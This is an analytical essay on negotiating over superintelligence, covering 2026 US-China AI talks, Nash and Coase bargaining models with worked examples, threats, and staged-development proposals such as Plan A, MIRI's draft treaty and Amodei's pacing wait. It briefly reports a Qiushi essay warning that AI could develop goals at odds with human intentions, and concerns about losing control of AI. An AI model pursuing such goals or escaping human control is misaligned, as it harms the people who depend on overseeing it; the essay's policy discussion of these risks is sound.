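# Bargaining over superintelligence: staged development, compensation and moral trade as alternatives to a single yes-or-no decision

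## The dispute over superintelligence and what a bargain would replace

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies are openly trying to, and governments, researchers and voters disagree about whether anyone should. Most people who argue about this in public treat it as a single decision to build or not to build. Less has been written about whether negotiation could settle disagreements that votes and debates do not. The parties could negotiate over development in steps, wider shares in the gains, payments to people who object, and exchanges between people whose moral views differ.

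In September 2026 the Trump administration adopted "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. President Trump signed an order on 29 September telling federal agencies to use the term and giving regulators 60 days to define it, as ChinaTechNews reported in *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). So when American officials speak of a "superintelligence dialogue" with China, they mean talks about AI of every kind, including the systems people already use, while the campaigners who want to ban superintelligence mean something much narrower.

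### The positions in late 2026

Supporters of prohibition have two main texts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. The second text is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 and Congress has not passed. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development.

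Several heads of AI companies want to slow AI development without rejecting it outright. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly agreed, according to ChinaTechNews in *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei opposed a general pause and asked for outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

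Anthropic also makes the fullest case for keeping a national lead, in its policy post *2028* (2026). It argues that whoever builds the most capable systems will shape the rules for them, and that AI may free authoritarian governments from needing human enforcers to watch and repress people. It says that Chinese laboratories are held back mainly by a lack of computing power, and that the United States and its allies make most of the best chips. Anthropic therefore wants the US to tighten export controls and stop Chinese firms from copying American models by training on their outputs, which it says could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It also argues that a close race would make AI less safe, because companies on both sides would feel pushed to release models before testing them properly and governments would be afraid to regulate. It expects safety talks with China to go best when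 America is well ahead.

Anthropic competes with the laboratories that these controls would hold back, so its account warrants some caution. Its claim about talks is also the weakest step in its argument. A large lead gives a country leverage but less reason to bargain, and the trailing country may see little benefit in a deal that keeps it behind. In September, Trump treated being ahead as a reason not to cooperate. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," Al Jazeera quoted him as saying in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

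The president grants that some regulation may be necessary, but he attributes the warnings to "negative forces" and says that "whoever wins AI wins". His adviser David Sacks objected to Amodei's November plan on different grounds, calling it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He was accusing established companies of wanting rules that suit themselves. Someone could agree with him and still think superintelligence is dangerous.

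These camps overlap more than one would expect from their slogans. Anthropic wants America ahead and its chief executive wants everyone to slow down, and these demands are compatible if the leading country uses part of its lead to proceed more cautiously. Some in the prohibition camp may also be open to negotiation, at least those who sincerely accept the Statement's terms for lifting the ban.

### Where the United States and China stand

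According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled laboratories pursuing the most advanced models. A bargain that left out either country would bind only one of the two competitors. Talks between them are the closest thing to a real negotiation over AI, but have so far produced little on the pace of development.

On 24 September 2026, just before he received President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to an Associated Press story (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). At the summit, the two leaders nonetheless agreed to set up a safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and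 China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese record of the talks was compatible but vaguer. In it, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not say when the line would start or how either side would handle a warning, EconoTimes noted in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Five days later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the line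 or what would follow an alert, according to the same outlet's *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, a remark that jacquesthibs (2026) examined in *Trump on superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. This was a change of tone from two months earlier, when Trump had wanted to leave things exactly where they were. Bessent gave the only specifics that day, saying that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account on the Chinese government's website, has one sentence on AI. In it, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to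 guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention joint guardrails or any agreement about military decisions.

So the guardrails are, for now, a promise of future action that only one of the two parties has announced. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, judged that the president had offered little from the trip beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues. The military rule, if both sides keep it, limits how armies use AI but not what laboratories build. Bessent likewise insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition", in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese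 firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

There are signs of worry in Beijing as well. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs observes, some readers may take this as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the essay does not call for slowing down. Officials in both capitals now talk about keeping AI under human control, but neither government has announced a step that would slow its own laboratories.

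### What a single verdict leaves out

Suppose a legislature or an international conference voted on the question, and the result was 51 to 49. A single verdict, one collective decision that binds everyone, would give the 51 everything they asked for on that question and the 49 nothing. This would be true even if most of the winners cared only mildly and the losers thought their lives were at stake, because such a vote counts people, not the strength of their reasons. Careful deliberation beforehand might change some minds, but if it still ends in one answer, those who remain in the minority still get nothing.

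Those losers may be people who fear superintelligence and have to live with it anyway, but a ban would have losers too. They would include companies and shareholders that have invested in building it, patients who might have lived to see treatments that only a superintelligence would find, and any government that expected its rival to cheat. An objector is anyone who opposes the current proposal, so the same person can support one proposal and object to another.

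A yes-or-no question also combines several issues that a package can settle separately: when to build, who builds, who inspects the work, and who gets the money. Someone who cares a lot about inspection and little about dates can concede on dates in exchange for stronger inspection. Negotiations ordinarily work this way, and a small example makes the terms for it easier to understand.

A café owner wants to stay open until midnight, but the lease requires the café to close at nine. Opening late would earn the owner an extra £500 a month. The tenant upstairs would lose sleep, but would accept that for £200 a month. If the two cannot agree, the café closes at nine, which is the default outcome, what happens without a deal. The owner offers the tenant £300 a month to consent. This is a side payment, money or another good that a party receives in return for its consent. Compared with the default,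 the owner ends up £200 a month better off and the tenant £100. The deal is a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one party gains and nobody loses, each by its own judgement. The surplus, the total gain over the default outcome, is £300 a month. It comes from opening late, and the side payment divides it so that the tenant is willing to agree.

Splitting the question can make the surplus larger. If £400 of the £500 comes in on Fridays and Saturdays, and those nights account for only £80 of the tenant's £200, then late opening midweek brings in £100 but costs the tenant £120. Late opening only at weekends yields a surplus of £320, compared with £300 for the whole week, but a landlord limited to a yes-or-no decision on late opening couldn't choose it.

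The café example makes bargaining look better than it is. The owner knows the café's takings, but the parties to a deal over superintelligence would be judging their gains by forecasts they dispute, so a deal could look like an improvement to both sides only because one of them is badly wrong. The example also leaves out the neighbours across the street, who hear the noise and get no payment. Nearly everyone would be in their position in a deal over superintelligence. A single verdict also has advantages that the example doesn't show. It is clear, and it gives nobody a reason to exaggerate a grievance in the hope of a larger payment.

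### Four sources of disagreement

Which bargain might work depends on why people disagree, and the camps above disagree for at least four different reasons.

The most obvious disagreement is about how likely a disaster is. Amodei wants time because he thinks safety work is behind. Trump says the critics are "bringing up things that won't happen". If they disagreed only about this, both would want to avoid the disaster that one expects and the other doesn't. Contingent contracts are meant for such disagreements, since their terms depend on whose forecast proves right. So is staged development, in which each step must wait until agreed conditions hold. Plan A and a proposed treaty to prevent superintelligence develop conditions of this kind. Such an agreement names triggers, which are observable events that start, stop or resume development. Someone who is confident that AI is safe should expect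 the stopping triggers never to occur, and so should find them easy to concede. Reluctance to concede them would suggest that the person is less confident than they sound, or that something else is at stake.

Often the dispute is about how the gains are divided. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies that whoever comes second gets little, so a country that expects to come second has reason to object even if the technology is safe. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei is projected to produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If those figures are about right, China can expect to fall further behind. The bargains that address this are side payments and benefit sharing, which gives other states access to AI's gains as money, services, computing power or ownership. Sacks's complaint is also about the division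 of gains, because it concerns who would profit from the rules.

Other objections would remain even with good evidence and a generous share of the benefits. Some people think humans should keep making certain decisions themselves, even if a machine would decide better. Others think delay is wrong because people die in the meantime of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. These are differences in moral values, and the bargain meant to address them is moral trade, an exchange that is possible because the parties hold different moral views.

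The remaining issue is control. Xi and Bessent say much the same thing about whether humans should stay in charge of AI, but there is no agreement in sight on which humans. Anthropic wants democratically elected governments to write the rules, and it ranks the prospect of a Chinese Communist Party lead among the greatest threats to a good outcome. Officials in Beijing are unlikely to accept this position as a starting point for talks. A share of the revenue does not address worries about who has control, because the payer could stop paying once it had the power to. Some bargains do address them by handing over some of the power itself, through ownership stakes, votes, vetoes or joint inspection.

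Real objections mix these sources, so it helps to ask what would resolve a given objection. The Statement on Superintelligence gives part of the answer by setting two conditions, scientific consensus and public buy-in. The first concerns forecasts, and the second mostly concerns control. Safety evidence alone would not satisfy a signatory who means both, and a yearly dividend from the government would not address that person's objection.

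## How the default outcome decides who pays whom

In the café example, the owner paid the tenant because the lease required the café to close at nine. If the lease had allowed late opening, the owner would have needed nobody's consent, and a tenant who wanted quiet evenings would have had to pay the owner to close at nine. The direction of payment changes even though the takings and the noise from late opening are the same in both cases.

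No agreement specifies what happens if talks over superintelligence fail. The result might be a race, a lead that nobody can challenge, or a ban that objectors manage to enforce, and the parties disagree about which is most likely. For the same agreement, a party could pay a large sum under one of these defaults and be paid under another.

### Nash's bargaining solution

The standard account of how a default shapes a deal comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash asked how much each of two parties should expect to gain when they can cooperate to their mutual benefit in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, bargain equally well and know exactly what the other wants. Real parties often hide their preferences, which causes more trouble as the number of parties grows.

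Each party gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much it wants that outcome. Let u₁ and u₂ be the parties' utilities from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities from the default. Nash's solution is the feasible agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where neither party may end up below its default. Each bracket is one party's gain over having no deal. Gains of 5 and 5 give a product of 25, while gains of 8 and 2 give only 16, so a lopsided deal does badly unless it adds a lot to the total.

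Nash had a reason for multiplying. He laid down conditions, or axioms, that a solution ought to meet, and proved that only this rule meets them all:

- The parties never settle for an agreement when another available one would be better for both (efficiency).
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally (symmetry).
- The units in which each party's utility is expressed make no difference (scale invariance). Nash built this into his definition of utility and did not list it separately.
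- If the parties would choose some agreement from a long list of options, they would also choose it from a shorter list that still contains it, as long as the default stays the same (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

To prove this, we can choose units so that the agreement with the largest product gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and the first agreement would, with the right odds, have a product above 1, which is already the largest available. The real options therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which gains also never add up to more than 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry together require gains of 1 and 1. The real options include this agreement, so by the last axiom the parties choose it there too.

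When the parties can pay each other, and value an extra dollar about the same however many they already have, the rule simplifies further. They choose the option with the largest total value, then transfer money until each has its default plus half the surplus. In Nash's own barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the numbers Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and they could not even out those gains without money.

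*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) points out that other solutions rest on different axioms. But equal division of a surplus has support beyond Nash's proof. The economist Ariel Rubinstein reached it by a different method in 1982. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020) reaches it by a third method, using a model in which each party chooses how tough to be and toughness raises the risk that talks collapse.

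### One plan, three defaults

In this example, builders want superintelligence soon and objectors oppose building it now. The invented figures below show what each of their three options is worth to each group, in billions of dollars.

| Option | Builders | Objectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Staged development | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Staged development is nobody's first choice, so it could easily lose if each side campaigns for its favourite. But it has the largest total payoff, so parties who can pay each other should choose it under any of the defaults below.

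If the default is a costly race, worth 2 to builders and 1 to objectors, the surplus from staged development is 11 − 3 = 8. Each group should gain 4, which leaves builders with 6 and objectors with 5. Staged development already gives them those amounts, so neither group pays the other.

Next, suppose that builders are well ahead and face little hindrance. The default is worth 5 to them and −3 to objectors, who expect to live with a danger they did not choose. The surplus is now 9 and each group gains 4.5, so builders should end with 9.5 and objectors with 1.5. Objectors therefore pay builders 3.5 to accept the slower plan.

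Finally, suppose objectors can block development altogether. The default is then the ban, worth 0 to builders and 8 to objectors, and staged development adds a surplus of only 3. Splitting that surplus equally should leave builders with 1.5 and objectors with 9.5, so builders pay objectors 4.5 for permission to proceed in stages.

| Default | Value to builders, objectors | Surplus | Nash's solution | Payments that both would accept |
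|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly race | 2, 1 | 8 | No payment | Anything from 4 by builders to 4 by objectors |
| Builders lead | 5, −3 | 9 | Objectors pay 3.5 | Anything from 1 by builders to 8 by objectors |
| Objectors can block | 0, 8 | 3 | Builders pay 4.5 | 3 to 6 by builders |

The last column matters because real negotiators are not equally skilled and may settle anywhere in the range, not just at the midpoint, which is Nash's solution. When objectors can block, builders pay wherever the parties settle, but when builders lead, they would pay only if they bargained very poorly.

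Builders finish with 9.5 in one case and 1.5 in another, under the same plan with the same costs and risks. In general, when money can change hands, a party ends with half the total value of the plan, plus half the difference between its own default and the other party's. It can therefore gain a dollar by raising its own default by two dollars or by lowering the other party's by the same amount.

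### Coase and the right to block

The economist Ronald Coase made a related argument about law in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). One of his examples is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat the crops. Coase argued that if the two can bargain at no cost, they will settle on the same number of cattle whether or not the rancher is liable for the damage. Liability affects only who pays whom. The rancher compensates the farmer for the crops if he is liable, and otherwise the farmer pays him to keep fewer cattle.

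The café works the same way if the owner and tenant split each gain equally. If the lease requires closing at nine, the owner pays the tenant £240 a month to open late at weekends, halfway between the tenant's £80 and the owner's £400. If the lease allows late opening, the tenant pays the owner £110 a month to close early midweek, halfway between the owner's £100 and the tenant's £120. Either way, the café opens late at weekends and closes early midweek.

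For superintelligence, this means that whoever holds the right to act or to block gets paid. No American law now forbids a company to build superintelligence, so people who want a slower pace have to offer something in return. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, companies would instead need Congress to change the law before they could proceed, and the public could ask for compensation. Even someone who expects a negotiated settlement has good reason to fight over the ban, since it would determine who pays.

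Coase stressed that bargaining usually does cost something, and then the law can affect what happens as well as who pays. The objectors in the second case may be millions of people with no way to collect $3.5 billion. If they can't raise it, builders might accept less, because staged development is worth 1 more to them than their default even with no payment. If their default had been worth 7 instead of 5, they would have built without payment, and a right to block would have protected objectors who couldn't raise the money.

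States often have no court to decide who holds which right, so their bargaining starts from what each government is able to do rather than what it has a right to do. Tomasik, who writes about compromise between groups with different values, accepts this and argues that those with more power get more of what they want in any such bargain.

### Why this is not a theory of fairness

Nash used "fair bargains" to mean the agreements that two rational people with equal bargaining skill would accept. His axioms govern how the parties divide their gains over the default, regardless of how the default came about. In the second case, objectors pay 3.5 because builders are in a position to endanger them. A householder who pays a neighbour not to burn the house down also ends up better off than with no deal, but the arrangement is unfair.

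In Tomasik's example of unequal power, two factions compete for control of the future, and each values victory at 100 and defeat at 0. One has an 80% chance of winning and the other 20%, so without a deal they expect 80 and 20. On the curve of possible compromises that Tomasik assumes, Nash's solution gives them about 88 and 34. The weaker faction gains more than the stronger one, 14 against 8, but still ends up with much less. At even odds, the same curve would give each side a little over 60.

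In Rasmusen's model, the more risk-averse party also gets a smaller share of the surplus, because it has more reason to avoid a breakdown in negotiations. Many people who object to superintelligence do so because they fear a disaster, so they could do badly in a negotiation even if they are right about the danger.

A theory of fairness could start from a different default. If everyone has a right not to be put at serious risk without consent, then builders owe objectors compensation whatever the balance of power. This is a moral argument about what the default ought to be, and people who accept it still need a way to put that default in place. Nash's solution is more useful for predicting what terms a party will get and what it would gain by changing its position before bargaining.

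### Trying to change the default

Nash (1950) assumed that neither party could affect the other without its consent. That assumption fails for superintelligence because builders can endanger objectors without their consent. Nash extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). Each party first commits to what it will do if there is no agreement, and those commitments together become the default.

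A threat improves a party's terms if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than itself. Suppose the United States threatens a measure that would leave China worse off by 3 and itself by 1. By the rule above, it gains half the difference, which is 1, without carrying out the threat. But if China can answer with a measure that would leave the United States worse off by 3 and itself by 1, the terms return to where they were, and each country would lose a further 4 if the talks failed. Between people with different moral values, one side may even threaten to destroy something that only the other cares about.

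In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (6 October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose a threat of this kind to get an agreement on the pace of AI development. They start from the view that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to bring about a mutual deal. The bargaining logic is the same whether a throttle on trade covers goods in general or only the chips that Chinese laboratories lack. Suppose China values a pacing deal at 4 and expects 6 without one. The United States could pay China more than 2 to agree, or threaten something that would reduce what China expects without a deal to below 4.

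A government that expects a threat to succeed will find it cheaper than a payment, because it would have to pay if its offer were accepted but would spend money on the threat only if it failed. But a threat doesn't answer the objection that Goldstein and Salib start from. It would leave China in second place and make its alternatives to the deal worse, so China would have strong reason to abandon the deal once it could withstand the throttling. Their premise supports improving the deal for China at least as well as it supports a threat.

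The proposal also works only if throttling hurts China more than America, and there is evidence against that. In the trade dispute of autumn 2025, China withheld critical minerals as leverage and was less exposed to American tariff threats than before, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. American farmers were losing billions of dollars in soybean sales, and China's internet regulator was telling companies not to buy chips from Nvidia. A government that already discourages purchases of American chips has less to lose from a cutoff, although its laboratories may see this differently. *Under cover of trade truce with Trump, China expands economic pressure toolkit* (2026) describes how Beijing has since added ways to retaliate, including laws to punish foreign entities that shift their supply chains.

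Trump and Xi moved towards more trade when they met in September. They promised to keep working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods, and the White House said that China would import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The chip restrictions that Washington tightened in November limit one kind of trade, but they can serve as a bargaining threat only if China could get them lifted by agreeing to something. American policy is unsettled on this point. On 2 December the research firm Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, described a choice between a transactional approach to China and firm enforcement of the controls, and expected something in between.

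A country that is behind can make threats too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears that the United States will go on to build superintelligence and threatens war unless American development slows. The two governments then sign an agreement that lets China verify the slowdown at American laboratories and might also give it access to older models or a share of the economic gains. The United States makes nearly all the concessions because its default outcome is now a war that could turn nuclear. Such a threat works only if the leader believes it, and both sides would have to judge its credibility under extreme pressure.

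### Would China want a deal?

None of this helps if China sees no need for an agreement. In September, Trump and Xi both rejected a slowdown (Forlini, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", and many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Experts told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop both want to contain China (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026).

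An American who met Communist Party advisers and laboratory directors in Beijing heard something similar. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he recalls mentioning that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. His counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Statements like these fit Goldstein and Salib's premise about second place, but they are weaker evidence that China would refuse every deal, since a government hoping for better terms has good reason to look uninterested.

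The most detailed argument that China will see a deal as unnecessary is a response to Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the plan as part of its scenario *AI 2040*. In the scenario, America has a significant lead by 2029 and enough extra computing power to widen it, so China wants a deal to avoid losing all its power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and questions whether it will grow, whether it would be enough for dominance, and whether Beijing would notice in time if it were. China already leads in batteries, electricity production and industrial robots, among much else. The critic doubts that a rising and confident country would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to prevent a defeat it does not expect.

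Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed with much of this. He replied that if China catches up, or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would want a deal is much weaker. But then the United States would have more reason to want one, because the party falling behind generally has more to gain from an agreement than the party in front. The critic accepted this point.

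It is a good reply to the claim that nobody would want a deal, but it doesn't show that both sides would want the same one. The trailing party has a poor default, so the three cases suggest it should also expect poor terms, which China says it will not accept. The leading party must still be better off with the agreement than without it. A shared danger would help more than a change in who leads, because in a race likely to end badly even for the winner, both defaults are low and there is a large surplus to divide.

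Some American officials assume that China would keep racing in any case. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quoted him when it urged the administration to test that claim through talks. Those who agree with Bessent can point to the roadmap to superintelligence announced by the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites that example but uses game theory to show that a moratorium need not go against a state's own interest. This shows that a deal is possible in principle, but not that either government sees its interests as the model requires.

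It is also unclear whether China is racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat America to superintelligence, and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of such a race comes almost entirely from American sources. It adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed. If so, threats meant to push China into a deal could help create the race the deal was supposed to prevent.

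The United States cannot easily settle the matter by pausing first. The nearest Chinese company might catch up after around six months of a unilateral American pause, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A smaller American lead would improve China's default outcome, so China could demand better terms. Two days before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, judged a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. The safety channel that came out of the summit, which required neither side to give up its place in the competition, fits that forecast.

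A deal is hardest to reach when both governments expect to do well without one. Suppose the best agreement is worth 11 in total, but Washington expects 7 from no agreement and Beijing expects 6. Together they expect 13, so no division of 11 can satisfy both. They may well be wrong. If the race is really worth 3 to the two of them together, as in the first case above, an agreement would create a surplus of 8 that neither recognizes. A side payment would not help, because it would only move value from one country to the other. One of them would first have to become less confident of winning or more afraid of the consequences of winning.

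## Staged and conditional development

Builders and objectors could sign an agreement without agreeing on how a race to superintelligence would end. They would have to agree on what to find out before anyone goes further, and on what developers could do after each possible result. They would then be negotiating over when to build and on what conditions, which gives them more to bargain over than whether to build.

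### Why both sides might prefer to wait

In this invented example, a builder and an objector want the same things and differ only in their forecasts. Both value safe superintelligence at 100, a disaster at −1,000, and never building at 0. The builder puts the chance of disaster at 5%, so the expected value of building now is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. The objector puts it at 50%, which makes the expected value −450. In a yes-or-no vote, the builder would vote to build and the objector would vote against it.

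Now suppose they could spend some years on tests and build only if the tests find no danger. Waiting has a cost, so safe superintelligence is worth only 80 if it arrives later. If the tests never miss a real danger, the options compare like this:

| Option | Builder | Objector |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 45 | −450 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 |
| Test first, then build if safe | 76 | 40 |

The builder and the objector each prefer testing first to the option they would have voted for. The builder loses some value to delay but avoids a small chance of an enormous loss. The objector gets a fair chance of benefits that a ban would rule out.

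Real tests would miss some dangers. In this example, the objector prefers testing to a ban only if the tests miss fewer than 8% of real dangers, while the builder prefers testing to building now even if they miss 60%. But even with perfect tests, the builder would rather build now if waiting cut the value of safe superintelligence below about 47. So people who agree to wait for evidence can still disagree about how good it must be and how long to look for it. Negotiators can compromise on both questions because they are matters of degree.

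Waiting is only useful if the parties can still change course afterwards, so irreversible steps have to come last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* applies this reasoning to training AI systems. Once somebody has trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments must control everyone who can run it, as well as the few companies able to train another. Nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so the limits in the draft agreement are deliberately conservative.

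### The terms of a staged deal

A staged deal has to settle at least five things:

- the starting restriction, which is what everyone stops doing on signing;
- the permitted uses, which are what people may go on doing;
- the trigger that moves the deal to its next stage;
- the judge who decides whether the trigger has occurred;
- the rule for resuming or stopping, including what happens if the judge cannot decide.

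The rule for what happens when the judge is undecided sets a new default outcome at every stage, though negotiators could easily neglect it. If a restriction stays until everyone agrees to lift it, those who want to proceed have to offer something, whereas a restriction that lapses on a fixed date requires an offer from those who want more time.

Three recent proposals specify these terms very differently. The AI Futures Project's Plan A came out in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, places the plan "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty".

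In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029. Alexander (2026), who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains the steps in *Introducing Plan A*. Both governments declare where their AI chips are and move them into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. The project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The world stops training new models for about a year but keeps using existing ones. Training then resumes on the condition that companies open their research, but not the finished models, to everyone.

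In the scenario, the two governments raise a shared ceiling on AI capability from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they pause again, once AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. They proceed to superintelligence only once they are very confident that they have solved this problem, which happens in 2040.

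The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the danger of losing control of AI, published its draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so new runs of that size would be prohibited, though people could keep using the existing model. The coalition would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, with exemptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. The halt could last for decades. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities.

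Amodei's proposal is much narrower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. A company with a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, according to the passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is part of a package of five measures, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Another measure would bar companies from crossing set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

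| | Plan A | MIRI's draft | Amodei's wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting restriction | No training of new models for about a year | No large training runs and no research towards superintelligence | A much stronger model may not help build the next one |
| Permitted uses | Existing models, then new ones below a shared ceiling | Existing models, narrow AI and small training runs | All other uses, subject to the rest of the package |
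| Trigger for the next stage | Confidence that the next step is safe | A record of success in alignment, among other conditions | 60 to 90 days pass |
| Judge | National regulators, then heads of government | A council that begins with the US and China | A government agency, if it chooses to extend the wait |
| If nobody decides | The ceiling stays, but new methods remain legal | The halt continues | The wait ends |

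### What each side would get

MIRI's draft would give opponents of superintelligence most of what they want. Builders would keep their current products, which are already valuable, but would lose the chance to make much better ones for a long time. The draft openly lists its drawbacks: forgone benefits, the end of the American lead, and losses for industry and financial markets.

Plan A is more generous to builders. They could resume training new models after about a year, and Rodriguez and Cox describe an economy that still grows extremely fast during the slowdown. Alexander tells people who want rapid progress that they would get more from the slow path than they now expect from the fast one, including a cure for cancer by 2035. That argument will persuade only people who already share the project's forecasts. Leading companies would also lose their secrets and their head start, and the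 project expects them to oppose the plan. Opponents of superintelligence would get roughly a decade's delay and a long pause just before the final step to superintelligence, but no promise that it will never be built.

Amodei's proposed 60-day wait after each new frontier model would be a small burden on builders, because researchers could carry on during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's own model of how AI progress speeds up, and found that the waits delayed superintelligence by about four months in total. Amodei had hoped for a much longer delay, arguing in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The four-month estimate depends on one model of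 a process that nobody has yet observed in full, and it covers the wait alone. The capability thresholds in the same package might cause longer delays.

Anthropic has adopted its own shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, 2026). In Gould and Bostock's model, a wait of this length would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The company has also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called that delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

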